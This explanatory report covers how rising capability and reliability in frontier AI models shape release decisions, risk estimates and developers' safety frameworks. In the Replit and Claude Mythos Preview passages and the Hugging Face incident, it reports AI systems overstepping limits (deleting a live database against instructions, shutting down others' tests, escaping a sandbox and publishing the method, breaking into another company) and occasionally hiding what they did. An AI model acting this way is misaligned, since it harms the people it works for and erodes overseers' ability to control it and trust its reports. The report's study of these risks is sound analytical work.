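# How improving model capabilities affect release decisions and judgements of deployment risk

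## What a release decision involves

A release decision is a developer's choice about whether to make an artificial intelligence model available to people outside the team that built it, and if so when, to whom and in what form. This section concerns general-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, Anthropic's Claude and Google DeepMind's Gemini, which write text and computer code, answer questions in most fields and increasingly carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves. A more capable model is more useful, but it may also do more damage, either because someone misuses it or because it acts in ways that nobody intended. Developers try to judge that risk before release, which is difficult because the same skill can often be used to help or to harm. For example, a model that can find a flaw in a program for its owner can also find it for an attacker.

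### The stages of a release

A model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which the developer adjusts during training until the model performs well. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. How far a developer can reverse a release decision therefore depends mostly on who holds the weights.

During training, only the developer has the model's weights, and it can stop training or delete the model. Some risk still exists, because a thief could copy the weights and no one could recover the copy. For this reason, the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) separated the risks of using a model from the risks of merely possessing one.

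Internal deployment usually comes next, when the developer's own staff use the model, for instance to write software. The company can switch the model off at any time, but it cannot so easily undo what the model has already done, such as writing code that now runs in the company's systems. Outsiders rarely see this stage. OpenAI says its current governance framework covers some internal uses where the risk is that a model gets around the company's oversight.

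The developer may then give restricted access to partners (vetted people or organisations), often with fewer safeguards than the public would get. It can revoke that access as long as the model runs on its servers. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, warned that vetting works poorly once partners can download the weights, because the developer cannot see whether partners pass them on. Even partners who can't download the weights can share passwords or screens.

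With general availability, any customer can use the model through an app or a programming interface, which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. The developer keeps the weights and can watch for suspicious use, close accounts, tighten the safeguards or withdraw the model. It cannot take back answers that users have already received.

Publishing a model's weights is the only stage of release that a developer can't undo. Anyone can then copy the weights, train the model further and remove its safeguards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international statement, treats misuse of such models as a shared problem because the risks cross borders and no one can reverse them. Solaiman points out that publishing weights also lets independent researchers study a model properly and keeps power from concentrating in a few rich companies.

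Plans to release a model gradually can fail. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion on hosted servers, intending to publish the weights later. According to Solaiman, the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release began.

### The basic terms

To distinguish the terms, suppose a locksmith firm has trained a new employee and must decide whether to send her out to customers.

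A model's capability is what it can do when it tries its best, and its reliability is how consistently it does a task correctly across repeated and varied attempts. For example, a locksmith who can open a high-security lock in the workshop, with every tool and no hurry, might succeed at sixty of a hundred different front doors, some with rusted locks, or at ninety-nine. Neither result shows whether she would go through the drawers once she was alone in a customer's house. Propensity, which is what a person or model tends to do when left to act, needs a separate test.

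Suppose a hundred burglars phone the firm in a year, each pretending to be locked out. 20 of them would get in anyway with a crowbar and an online video, and 70 would get in with the locksmith's help. Her uplift is the amount her help raises a person's chance of success above what it would be with the other tools available. In this case it is 50 percentage points, or 50 extra burglaries a year if the firm helps every caller.

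The firm can ask for proof of address as a safeguard, a measure that lowers the chance or the size of harm. If the check turns away 90 of the hundred burglars, the other ten still get help. Seven of those ten break in, but only two would have managed it alone. The five extra burglaries are the residual risk, the risk that remains despite the firm's safeguards.

Marginal risk is the risk the firm adds to what other suppliers already create. If a rival opens doors for anyone who asks, the ten burglars could have gone there instead, and seven would still have succeeded. The firm's marginal risk is then zero, although its residual risk is still five burglaries. If the rival closes, the firm's marginal risk rises to five, even though its own conduct hasn't changed.

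OpenAI's *Paris summit update on voluntary commitments* (2025) lists safeguards for AI models, including training the model to refuse, removing data, monitoring use and enforcing rules against users who break them. Another safeguard is a classifier, a separate AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks risky ones. If a firm publishes the model's weights, people can use the model without getting past the firm's checks. A model can serve millions of people at once, so even a tiny failure rate can mean many failures.

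The choice of baseline can determine the result of a risk assessment before any testing starts. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic measured added risk against search engines and textbooks. It left other companies' language models out of the baseline because it feared that each company would otherwise excuse its own dangerous model by pointing to someone else's. Under this policy, a model's added risk counts in full even if a competitor's model already poses the same risk.

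### Who takes part

The developer decides whether to release a model and usually does most of the testing. Under OpenAI's (2023) framework, a "Preparedness" team tests models and reports to an advisory group of staff from across the company, which advises the leadership and the board. Anthropic's chief executive explained in *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit* (2023) that the board adopted the policy as a formal directive and answers to a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company. Most of the people involved in these decisions still work for a business that earns money by releasing models.

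Outside testers are partly independent of the developer, but they rely on it for access before release. They include academic groups, specialist firms and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Part of their work is red teaming, which means trying to draw harmful behaviour out of a model as an attacker would. Customers create demand for a model and later provide evidence about it, because they use it in ways that no test anticipated. Governments test models and also make law. When Anthropic (2026) announced a new version of its policy, it listed California, New York and the European Union as places that had begun to require published plans for managing catastrophic risks. People who never use a model but could be harmed by its misuse have a say in the decision only through their governments.

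### From GPT-2 to the first frameworks

OpenAI made release a public controversy in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications*. The model had 1.5 billion parameters and could continue a text for several coherent paragraphs. OpenAI feared that people would use it for misleading news, impersonation and spam, so it held back the full model and published a much smaller one. In May it called this approach "staged release", meaning that it would publish larger versions one after another so that people had time to study each before the next. The versions had 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. Because each stage made the model's weights public, OpenAI could not recall a version after releasing it and could only withhold later ones.

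While OpenAI held back the largest version of GPT-2, four outside research groups studied it under agreements with the company. OpenAI reported their results in *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* and *GPT-2 1.5B release*. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. A Cornell team asked people to rate the credibility of its text on a ten-point scale, and the average score rose with model size, from 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version to 6.72 for the next and 6.91 for the largest. OpenAI took the small final increase, 0.19 points, as a reason to publish the largest version, but the increase from the 355-million version, which it had released in May, was 0.84. A developer that compares each stage only with the one before can underestimate the total change.

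OpenAI had also seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. It expected misuse to become more likely as the generated text became more reliable and coherent.

Critics doubted that the delay had achieved much. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Vanya Cohen, who rebuilt the model, told MIT Technology Review that withholding it did more to slow research on countermeasures than to slow copying (*OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019). Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, agreed that the staged release didn't help much because the work was so easy to replicate, but thought the precedent might be useful. OpenAI had itself relied on marginal risk in May, when it argued that many others could already train a model like the 355-million-parameter version.

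For GPT-2, OpenAI weighed a list of considerations at each stage, without a preset rule for when to stop. In 2023 developers began to write such rules. The research organisation METR, then named ARC Evals, helped develop the idea and explained it in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). Under such a policy, a developer states which dangerous abilities its current precautions can handle, tests for those abilities regularly, and pauses if a model's abilities exceed what the precautions can handle. Anthropic published the first such policy in September. At that November's summit, Amodei described its "if-then structure" and compared AI to an industry in which any new car might unexpectedly have a rocket boost.

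*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) gives an example of a commitment triggered by a model that can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer may offer such a model only where a determined person would reliably fail to get that advice, and may store the weights only where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot meet these conditions should neither deploy the model nor keep its weights.

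A commitment to take precautions once a model gains a dangerous ability appeals to people who disagree about the danger, because it requires precautions soon if the ability arrives soon and little more than testing if it never does. It works only if tests can detect when a model has gained the ability, and METR warned from the start that nobody could be sure of building tests that caught the early signs without constant false alarms. METR also expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient.

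OpenAI followed in December 2023 with a rule that it would deploy only models that scored medium risk or below after safeguards. It would score each model as low, medium, high or critical in four areas, before and after safeguards. Google DeepMind's framework came next and let the company choose precautions case by case.

The first prominent test of this logic came in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic's policy required stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3, if a model reached a threshold of dangerous ability or if the company could not yet show that the model was far enough below it. *Activating ASL3 protections* reports that Anthropic applied them to Opus 4 as a precaution, without having established that the model needed them. According to the two models' system card, a document describing their tests and safety findings, Anthropic released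 the weaker Sonnet 4 under the previous level of protection.

The new classifiers targeted extended help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, not single facts that are commonly available. More than 100 security controls protected the weights, including a limit on how fast data could leave the company's systems, so that a thief would need a long time to copy such large files. Because Anthropic writes its own conditions for release, it was able to narrow the security standard on 14 May, days before the release, to exclude sophisticated insiders. Anthropic (2026) lists this change in its policy's history as a minor revision.

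### What changed in 2026

When Anthropic wrote its 2023 policy, language models were essentially chat programs. Anthropic observed that by February 2026 they could browse the web, run code and take many steps without supervision. That month it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the company's threshold for automating AI research, but said this was becoming harder to conclude with confidence.

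The change was clearest in software security. In 2023, OpenAI reserved its "high" score for models that could, among other things, find valuable weaknesses in well-defended systems without human help and show how to exploit them. In 2026, leading models did expert work of this kind. One of them was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic at first released only to selected organisations. Withholding GPT-2 for nine months deprived the public of a somewhat better text generator, but if a developer withholds a model that finds serious flaws, software owners lose help in repairing them. If the developer releases it to everyone, attackers can use it to find the flaws before the owners have repaired them.

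## How gains in capability and reliability change benefits and risks

As a model improves, its benefits and harms may grow at different rates. Splitting each into the quantities that produce it makes the trade-off easier to follow, because gains in capability change some of these quantities and gains in reliability change others.

### Expected benefit and expected harm

An expected value is an average over possible results, each multiplied by its probability. For a model in use over a day or a year, three formulas cover the main effects:

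- Expected benefit = uses × value per use
- Expected accident harm = uses × serious-error rate × cost per error
- Expected misuse harm = attempts × chance that the safeguards fail × added chance of success × damage

The locksmith's five extra burglaries fit the third formula: 100 attempts × 10% × 50%, which the cost of a burglary then multiplies.

Capability changes most of the terms. People give a more capable model more work and harder work, so the number of uses and the value of each both rise. Errors also do more harm, because people let the model do more. A model that only suggests code can waste a programmer's afternoon, while one with access to a company's systems can destroy its records. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) mentions an AI assistant from the coding company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding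 it. In the misuse formula, capability raises the added chance of success and the damage, and it may attract more attempts.

More reliable models make serious errors less often, but as people come to trust a model, they give it more work and check it less. Criminals also benefit from dependable help, so reliability raises the added chance of success in the misuse formula. The chance that the safeguards fail depends mostly on how much work the developer puts into them.

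Here is an invented example for accidents.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks a day | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Value per task | $5 | $20 |
| Serious errors | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Cost per serious error | $100 | $1,000 |
| Benefit a day | $5,000 | $400,000 |
| Accident harm a day | $100 | $2,000 |
| Net benefit a day | $4,900 | $398,000 |

The new model makes a tenth as many serious errors per task, but people use it twenty times as much, so it makes two serious errors a day where the old one made one. Each error also costs ten times as much, so the harm from accidents rises twentyfold, from $100 to $2,000 a day. To keep the harm at $100 a day, the error rate would have needed to fall 200-fold, to one in 200,000 tasks. Net benefit still rises about eightyfold, and most people would call the new model an improvement. They might hesitate if the $400,000 benefit went to users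 and the $2,000 in harm fell on somebody else, such as people whose medical records the model had leaked.

Harm from misuse can grow faster than harm from accidents. Suppose that 100 people a year try to commit some crime with the old model, the safeguards fail 10% of the time, the model's help adds 5 percentage points to the chance of success, and each success does $1 million of damage. Expected misuse harm is then $500,000 a year. If the new model adds 50 points and each success does $10 million of damage, expected harm rises to $50 million a year. To bring it back to $500,000, the developer would need safeguards that fail only 0.1% of the time. But $50 million is still well below the new model's net benefit of about $145 million a year, so on these averages the developer should release it.

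### Rare catastrophes

An average is a good guide when harms are frequent enough to count and small enough to remedy. With two serious errors a day, or 730 a year, the developer soon learns whether its estimate was correct and can compensate the victims.

Now suppose the new model also brings a one in 100,000 chance each year of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected harm is $10 million a year, and release still looks right. If the chance is really one in 1,000, the expected harm is $1 billion, several times the benefit. The developer can't learn from experience which figure is correct, because a year without a catastrophe is at least 99.9% likely either way. Testing doesn't help much either. A tester needs about 3,000 trials without a failure to be 95% confident that failures happen less than once in 1,000 trials, and about 300,000 to be equally confident that they happen less than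 once in 100,000. The trials would also have to resemble the situation in which the catastrophe might occur, which nobody has seen. The release decision can then depend on a probability that is close to a guess.

Copies of a model also share its flaws, so twenty thousand copies may all make the same mistake on the same day, whereas human workers make mistakes at different times and for different reasons.

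Rabanser and colleagues designed a safety score for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. The score multiplies the probability that an agent breaks a rule by the expected severity when it does. A minor violation counts 0.25 and the gravest counts 1, so a catastrophe weighs only as much as four minor violations. The researchers kept the score out of their overall reliability average because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% could still have a good average. They recommend treating safety as a hard constraint that good results elsewhere can't offset. Aviation already works with such constraints, and the US Federal Aviation Administration's target is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

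### Long tasks and small gains

If a task takes 100 steps and any mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes the task 37% of the time (0.99^100). At 99.9% per step, it completes the task 90% of the time, and at 95%, only 0.6% of the time.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) suggests that the length of task a model can complete may indicate its economic value better than its score on short tasks. If each step succeeds independently with probability p and the model cannot correct mistakes, the longest task it completes with probability s has ln s ÷ ln p steps. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time therefore has an even chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.9%, the figure is about 693. This gain of less than one percentage point would hardly show on a test of short questions, but it makes the feasible task ten times longer.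 *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that task length grows in proportion to one divided by the error rate. If developers' computing power keeps growing exponentially and errors keep falling as they usually do with more computing power, task length also grows exponentially.

Harmful projects can also take many steps. For example, an attack on a company's network might involve finding a flaw, writing code to exploit it, stealing passwords and moving from one machine to the next. If the attack takes 100 steps, a model that improves from 95% to 99% reliability on each step raises its chance of completing the attack from about 0.6% to about 37%. The added chance of success in the misuse formula grows about sixtyfold, although a test of single steps would show a gain of only four percentage points.

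Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports a jump in the ability to exploit flaws in the Firefox browser. The earlier Claude Opus 4.6 had turned such flaws into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic later used the same flaws, which Firefox's maker, Mozilla, had by then repaired, to create a test of 250 attempts. Mythos Preview reliably picked out the most useful flaws and could exploit four of them, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and not dependably. The test left out the browser's sandbox, a barrier that confines hostile code, so it overstates the danger to someone using the real browser. The jump may also reflect a new skill more than steadier execution of old ones.

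The assumption that steps fail independently is often wrong. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tests agents on chains of linked requests to other software. GPT-5.5 succeeded at 94.9% of the requests when it did each one separately. If failures were independent, it would complete 35% of 20-request chains, but it completed 72.7%. Lenient grading probably explains part of the gap, because the graders checked only the end of a chain and the earlier results that later requests depended on. The rest seems to be real competence. The paper's explanation is that a longer chain has more chances to include the one request that the agent can't handle.

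*APPSim-Bench* (2026) found a similar result for phone apps. GPT-5 completed 43.62% of tasks with up to five steps, 31.43% of those with six to ten, and 14.07% of the longest. If steps succeeded or failed independently, doubling a task's length would square the chance of success, and 43.62% would fall to 19%. The models in both tests date from 2025 and the first half of 2026, so the drop on longer tasks matters more than the success rates themselves.

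This correction weakens a developer's argument from single steps that a long attack would fail, since that reasoning would have predicted 35% when the actual figure was 72.7%. It also suggests another way for risk to jump. If one hard step blocks a whole project, improvement on the other steps has no effect, and the project becomes possible all at once when a model masters the hard step.

Users can make a released model more reliable by building a system around it. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes MAKER, a system that splits the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, among many agents. The error rate per step barely changed as the puzzle grew, and fairly small models did about as well on each step as more advanced ones. Such systems can work because repeating a step reduces errors. If three independent attempts at a step each go wrong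 1% of the time and the majority decides, the error rate drops to about 0.03%, and a 100-step task succeeds 97% of the time instead of 37%. The Towers of Hanoi is unusually well suited to this method because every step has a known right answer. Still, an attacker who builds a good system around a released model may get more out of it than the developer did when testing the model alone.

### The mountaineering guide

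Anthropic made the best-known argument that a better-behaved model can be more dangerous. In April 2026, it described Claude Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model on essentially every measure, meaning the model behaved most as the company intended. But it also said the model probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released. Anthropic compared the model to a seasoned mountaineering guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless novice because clients hire the expert for harder climbs and the expert can take them to the most dangerous parts of the mountain.

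Anthropic gave three reasons why this applies to models. A more capable model does more damage when it acts on a bad intention or a misunderstanding. It often solves problems in ways that ordinary users find hard to follow, so casual supervisors catch fewer mistakes. And because it usually does well, people give it more freedom and watch it less closely. In the accident formula, greater capability directly raises the harm per error. Poor supervision raises it further because mistakes continue longer before anybody notices, and the extra freedom raises both the harm per error and the number of uses.

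Anthropic's staff saw early versions of a model do things nobody had asked for. A researcher asked one version to stop a single test that was running on a server, and it shut down everyone's similar tests, despite warnings to be careful. Another version, told to break out of a sealed computer and send the researcher a message, did so and then posted details of its method on public websites. On rare occasions early versions also hid what they had done. Anthropic's monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million sessions of its coding tool. At that rate, a service with ten million sessions a day could have up to ten cover-ups in that time.

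The most persuasive part of this evidence is Anthropic's report that even the early versions were less prone to unwanted actions than Opus 4.6, yet did things that alarmed the company. A lower rate of bad behaviour coexisted with worse incidents, as expected from the argument.

The evidence is weaker for the model that partners received. All the severe incidents came from earlier versions, and Anthropic changed the training several times in response. It saw no clear cover-ups by the final version, although that version still took reckless shortcuts when less was at stake. The claim that the finished model carried the greatest risk is therefore a forecast based on earlier versions. The number of incidents, a few dozen, is also hard to interpret alone. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview widely and often gave it more access than earlier models, so it would probably have caused more incidents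 even if it were equally cautious. Comparing the total damage from each model over the same period would show whether risk had risen, but testing whether the model itself was riskier would require comparing them on the same work with the same permissions.

The comparison with a guide also leaves out the people who decide what a model may do. A model gets access to a company's servers only if someone grants it. Anthropic advised its partners not to use Mythos Preview where a reckless action could do harm that is hard to reverse, and a partner that follows this advice limits the harm each error can do, however skilled the model is. The argument implies that risk will increase if people extend their trust faster than errors become rarer, not that capability must increase risk. In the invented example, the error rate fell tenfold but would have needed to fall 200-fold to keep risk from rising.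 People have a strong incentive to extend trust that quickly, because much of a capable model's value comes from letting it work alone.

### Whether reliability follows capability

Developers would have less to worry about if reliability improved as much as capability. To test whether it does, Rabanser and colleagues studied 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 general tasks, such as finding facts on the web and working with files, and 26 simulated customer-service cases. The researchers ran every task five times, reworded the instructions, made tools fail on purpose and asked each agent how confident it was in its answer.

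Reliability improved only a little over those two years, with moderate gains in customer service and almost none on the general tasks. Agents often failed at a task they had solved on another run, and rewording a request without changing its meaning still made some models fail. Smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as large ones. The researchers suggest that large models can solve a problem in more ways and so vary more between runs. The way consistency is measured may also contribute, since an agent that fails a task all five times gets a perfect consistency score.

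Other results were more encouraging. Recent models' stated confidence matched their actual success rate better than earlier models' did, and the most capable model from each company broke the fewest rules. The most common violation was getting a charge or refund wrong. However, the study used only two sets of tasks, which is a narrow base for conclusions about all work, and the researchers relied on a language model to judge violations. They also excluded deliberate attacks, so the results are much more relevant to accidents than to misuse.

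Inconsistency hurts honest users more than it hurts some attackers. If a model succeeds at a task on 80% of independent attempts, it has a 33% chance of succeeding five times in a row, which is too low for a business that needs every refund to be correct. But it has a 99.97% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, which is enough for a thief who can keep trying unnoticed. Improving capability without improving reliability may therefore increase misuse more than benefit. Consistency also matters to attackers when a failed attempt would expose them or use up a rare material.

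Reliability also depends on whether a model declines questions it can't answer correctly. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a set of questions, originally 6,000 on 42 topics, that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis uses to test this. The firm's *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. It measures how often a model guesses when it can't answer correctly. A model that answers 90% of the questions correctly and guesses wrongly at the rest has a hallucination rate of 100%, although only 10% of its answers are wrong.

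In autumn 2026 the hallucination rate had no simple relationship with capability. In September Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had brought the rate down from 92% to 51% with only a modest gain in accuracy. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored higher on the firm's overall intelligence index but had a rate of 59%. Google's models guessed far less. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports that Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly, ten percentage points more than Gemini 4 Argon, but its hallucination rate rose from 4% to 11%. Wrong answers therefore rose from about 2% of all questions to about 5%, calculated by multiplying each model's hallucination rate by the share of questions it did not answer correctly.

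LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had a rate of 8%, the lowest after Google's. The rate seems to depend heavily on how a developer trains a model to handle uncertainty, and much less on the model's knowledge.

A model that often guesses when it doesn't know the answer can still give fewer wrong answers overall if it knows more. Claude Fable 5.2 was the most accurate model, at 79%, and its net score of 67 (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong) implies that it was wrong on about 12% of questions. It guessed on more than half of the questions it didn't know, but there were far fewer of these than for its rivals. The older Claude Opus 5.5 guessed on 50% of the questions it didn't know and, by the same calculation, was wrong on about 17% of all questions.

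Training a model to admit ignorance instead of guessing protects honest users from confident false answers. It also makes the model more useful to attackers, because a false answer may lead them to pursue a plan that won't work.

### The cost of delay

A developer can delay releasing a risky model until it has better safeguards, but people go without its benefits in the meantime. In the invented example, each day of delay costs $393,100, the difference between the two models' net benefits. A 30-day delay costs $11.8 million but avoids about $4 million in harm from misuse of the new model, so the net cost is nearly $8 million. If the developer uses the month to cut the safeguards' failure rate from 10% to 1%, misuse harm falls from $50 million a year to $5 million, and the savings cover the delay's net cost about two months after release. If the failure rate falls only to 9%, the savings are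 $5 million a year, and recovering the cost takes about a year and a half, by which time the developer would probably have replaced the model.

The developer can also release sooner with safeguards that block too much. Anthropic did this in June 2026 when it released Claude Fable 5 to the public, two months after giving selected partners Mythos Preview, a model of the same class. Classifiers passed risky requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said it wanted a safe release as soon as possible, even if the safeguards were too broad. The safeguards took effect in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but they affected people working in biology and chemistry much more, because most requests about those subjects went to the weaker model.

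The company listed large benefits. The payments firm Stripe reported that Fable 5 had changed a codebase of 50 million lines in a day, which would have taken a team more than two months by hand. Anthropic's protein designers said that Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, made parts of drug design about ten times faster. Nine of 14 protein targets yielded strong drug candidates. But most Fable 5 users could not get that help, because the classifiers redirected biology questions. The drug-design results therefore support access for vetted researchers but can't be counted as a benefit of the general release.

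Critics can object that developers measure a model's risks but only assert its benefits. The Stripe figure comes from a customer, appears in the seller's announcement and relies on an estimate of how long people would have taken. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* likewise promises better results on demanding tasks at lower cost. Outside evidence was mixed. Artificial Analysis confirmed that GPT-6.2 Astra scored higher overall than GPT-6 Astra, but found no improvement on its index of coding agents. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thought the model was brilliant at hard problems but bad at working out what the user wanted. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), he described most users' feedback as negative. Anthropic concluded that the potential of Mythos Preview, especially for defending software, justified its risks, but presented this as a belief.

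However, the objection overstates how well risks can be measured. Tests of dangerous abilities mainly help estimate one term of the misuse formula, the added chance of success. Nobody knows how many people will try to misuse a new model or how much damage they would do. What customers pay provides some evidence of benefits. A company that spends $50 on a million tokens (short pieces of text) from Fable 5 presumably expects to gain at least $50 from them. But prices don't reflect effects on people outside the sale, including those who are safer because somebody else repaired a program and those harmed by a misused model.

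Outsiders can check some benefits quickly. Mozilla fixed the flaws that Claude Opus 4.6 helped find in Firefox and released the fixes in version 148. Benefits in drug design take longer to confirm, because a promising molecule needs years of trials before anyone knows whether it helps patients.

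## Fixing the conditions for release in advance

A developer that waits until a model is finished before deciding how much risk to accept makes that decision when it faces the most pressure to release. It has already paid for the training, customers are waiting, and a rival may be about to launch. Developers therefore try to set release conditions in their safety frameworks before any model has the dangerous abilities those conditions cover.

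Early conditions also give staff time to build safeguards. Anthropic intended its first policy to require protections before a model could launch, so that teams across the company would work on them early enough. It says the policy led it to develop classifiers against chemical and biological weapons in order to meet its own standard. Outsiders can also compare what a company does with what it wrote when it had less to lose.

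The drawback of fixing conditions in advance is that somebody has to define abilities no model has yet shown and safeguards nobody has built. In 2023 Anthropic described its lower safety levels in detail but left level 4 and above largely undefined, hoping to specify them once it knew more about later models.

### The frameworks compared

Before the revisions of 2026, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve developers with published frameworks, including Microsoft, Amazon and the South Korean company Naver, but none from China. The table below compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate governance framework to explain how it complies with new laws, but it still treats the Preparedness Framework as the foundation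 for managing the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

| | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by misaligned models; automated research | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research and misalignment |
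| Thresholds | Four, each with planned precautions | "High" and "Critical" in each area | "Critical" levels for every risk, and lower "tracked" levels for some |
| Before internal use | No fixed test; a published analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research | Security controls at High; safeguards against misaligned behaviour before large-scale internal use at High in cybersecurity; a halt to development at Critical until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | For automated research and misalignment, an approved risk assessment before high-risk internal use; for misuse, security for the weights but no further safeguards |
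| Before release | Weapons protections at least as strong as those of 2025; a published analysis if the model is significantly more capable | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Remaining risk at an acceptable level, with a safety case if the model has reached a critical level |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee | An "appropriate governance function", not named |
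| Weighing benefits | Required in every risk report | Not among the listed factors for judging safeguards | Allowed for publishing weights; otherwise only a general aim of balancing safety with innovation |

These frameworks cover only extreme harm. By OpenAI's definition, harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it does economic damage worth hundreds of billions of dollars. A wave of AI-assisted fraud costing $50 billion would fall outside that definition, and OpenAI would deal with it under its ordinary rules.

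The companies agree about weapons and automated research but differ on other risks. Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks, although it first gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners. A framework therefore doesn't include every condition a developer applies to a release. Google DeepMind covers harmful manipulation, meaning the use of a model to change people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale in high-stakes situations, whereas OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in 2025.

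Each company measures uplift against a fixed point in the past. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI compares the help a model gives with the help available from 2021 tools. Google DeepMind's baseline is a world without generative AI, and Anthropic's baseline for novel weapons is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A fixed baseline prevents the mistake OpenAI risked with GPT-2, when it compared each version with the one before.

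Developers can also set similar thresholds at very different levels. Anthropic's threshold for automated research includes a doubling of the pace of AI progress that plausibly comes from AI doing the research. OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement requires either a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months, or an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists. If AI tripled the pace of progress without producing such an agent, it would cross Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's. Google DeepMind gives no number and refers to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

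In April 2026, Meta replaced its framework with a version that its *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) calls more rigorous. The new *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* derives its thresholds from catastrophic outcomes in three areas: cybersecurity, chemical and biological risks, and loss of control. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) shows how the company applied the framework that July. Meta could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, had reached "high risk" in cybersecurity and in chemical and biological risks. It then added safeguards, concluded that the remaining risk was "moderate or lower" in all three areas, and released the model. This resembles OpenAI's 2023 rule, which also set a maximum for the risk left after safeguards. In version 1.1 of its earlier framework, Meta had committed to stop developing any model that reached a critical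 threshold if it could not reduce the risk.

xAI, which develops the Grok models, has expanded its framework as the law has developed. It wrote the December 2025 version to comply with a Californian statute and divided the risks into malicious use and loss of control (xAI, 2025). By June 2026, the framework drew on the European Union's code of practice and treated offensive cybersecurity and harmful manipulation as separate risks (xAI, 2026). The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) concludes that the frameworks of all five companies "have weak teeth".

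### OpenAI's Critical threshold in use

Developers have usually acted on a threshold once they could no longer rule out that a model had reached it. Anthropic did so with Claude Opus 4 in 2025, and Meta did so with Muse Spark 1.1. The hardest case so far is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, because OpenAI's rule for a Critical model was to halt further development until the company had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

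On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical ability in cybersecurity. A model has this ability if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls and let other work continue.

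OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's largest planned training run was still on hold on 18 August. OpenAI had already stopped some training for two weeks after a separate incident, in which AI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. New monitoring took roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models used.

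OpenAI restarted a large run on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model was Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. OpenAI released the model publicly two days later, but at first limited its most advanced hacking abilities to a group of testers (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026).

The threshold clearly had an effect. OpenAI delayed a valuable model, spent heavily on security and told the public what it had found. But it did not halt all development, which a reader of the 2025 text might have expected it to do. It had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but eleven days after the first warning about Astra, it still described that update as a future step. OpenAI therefore set out the safeguards for a Critical model in blog posts when the model was nearly ready, and 25 days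 after the first warning it decided for itself that it met them.

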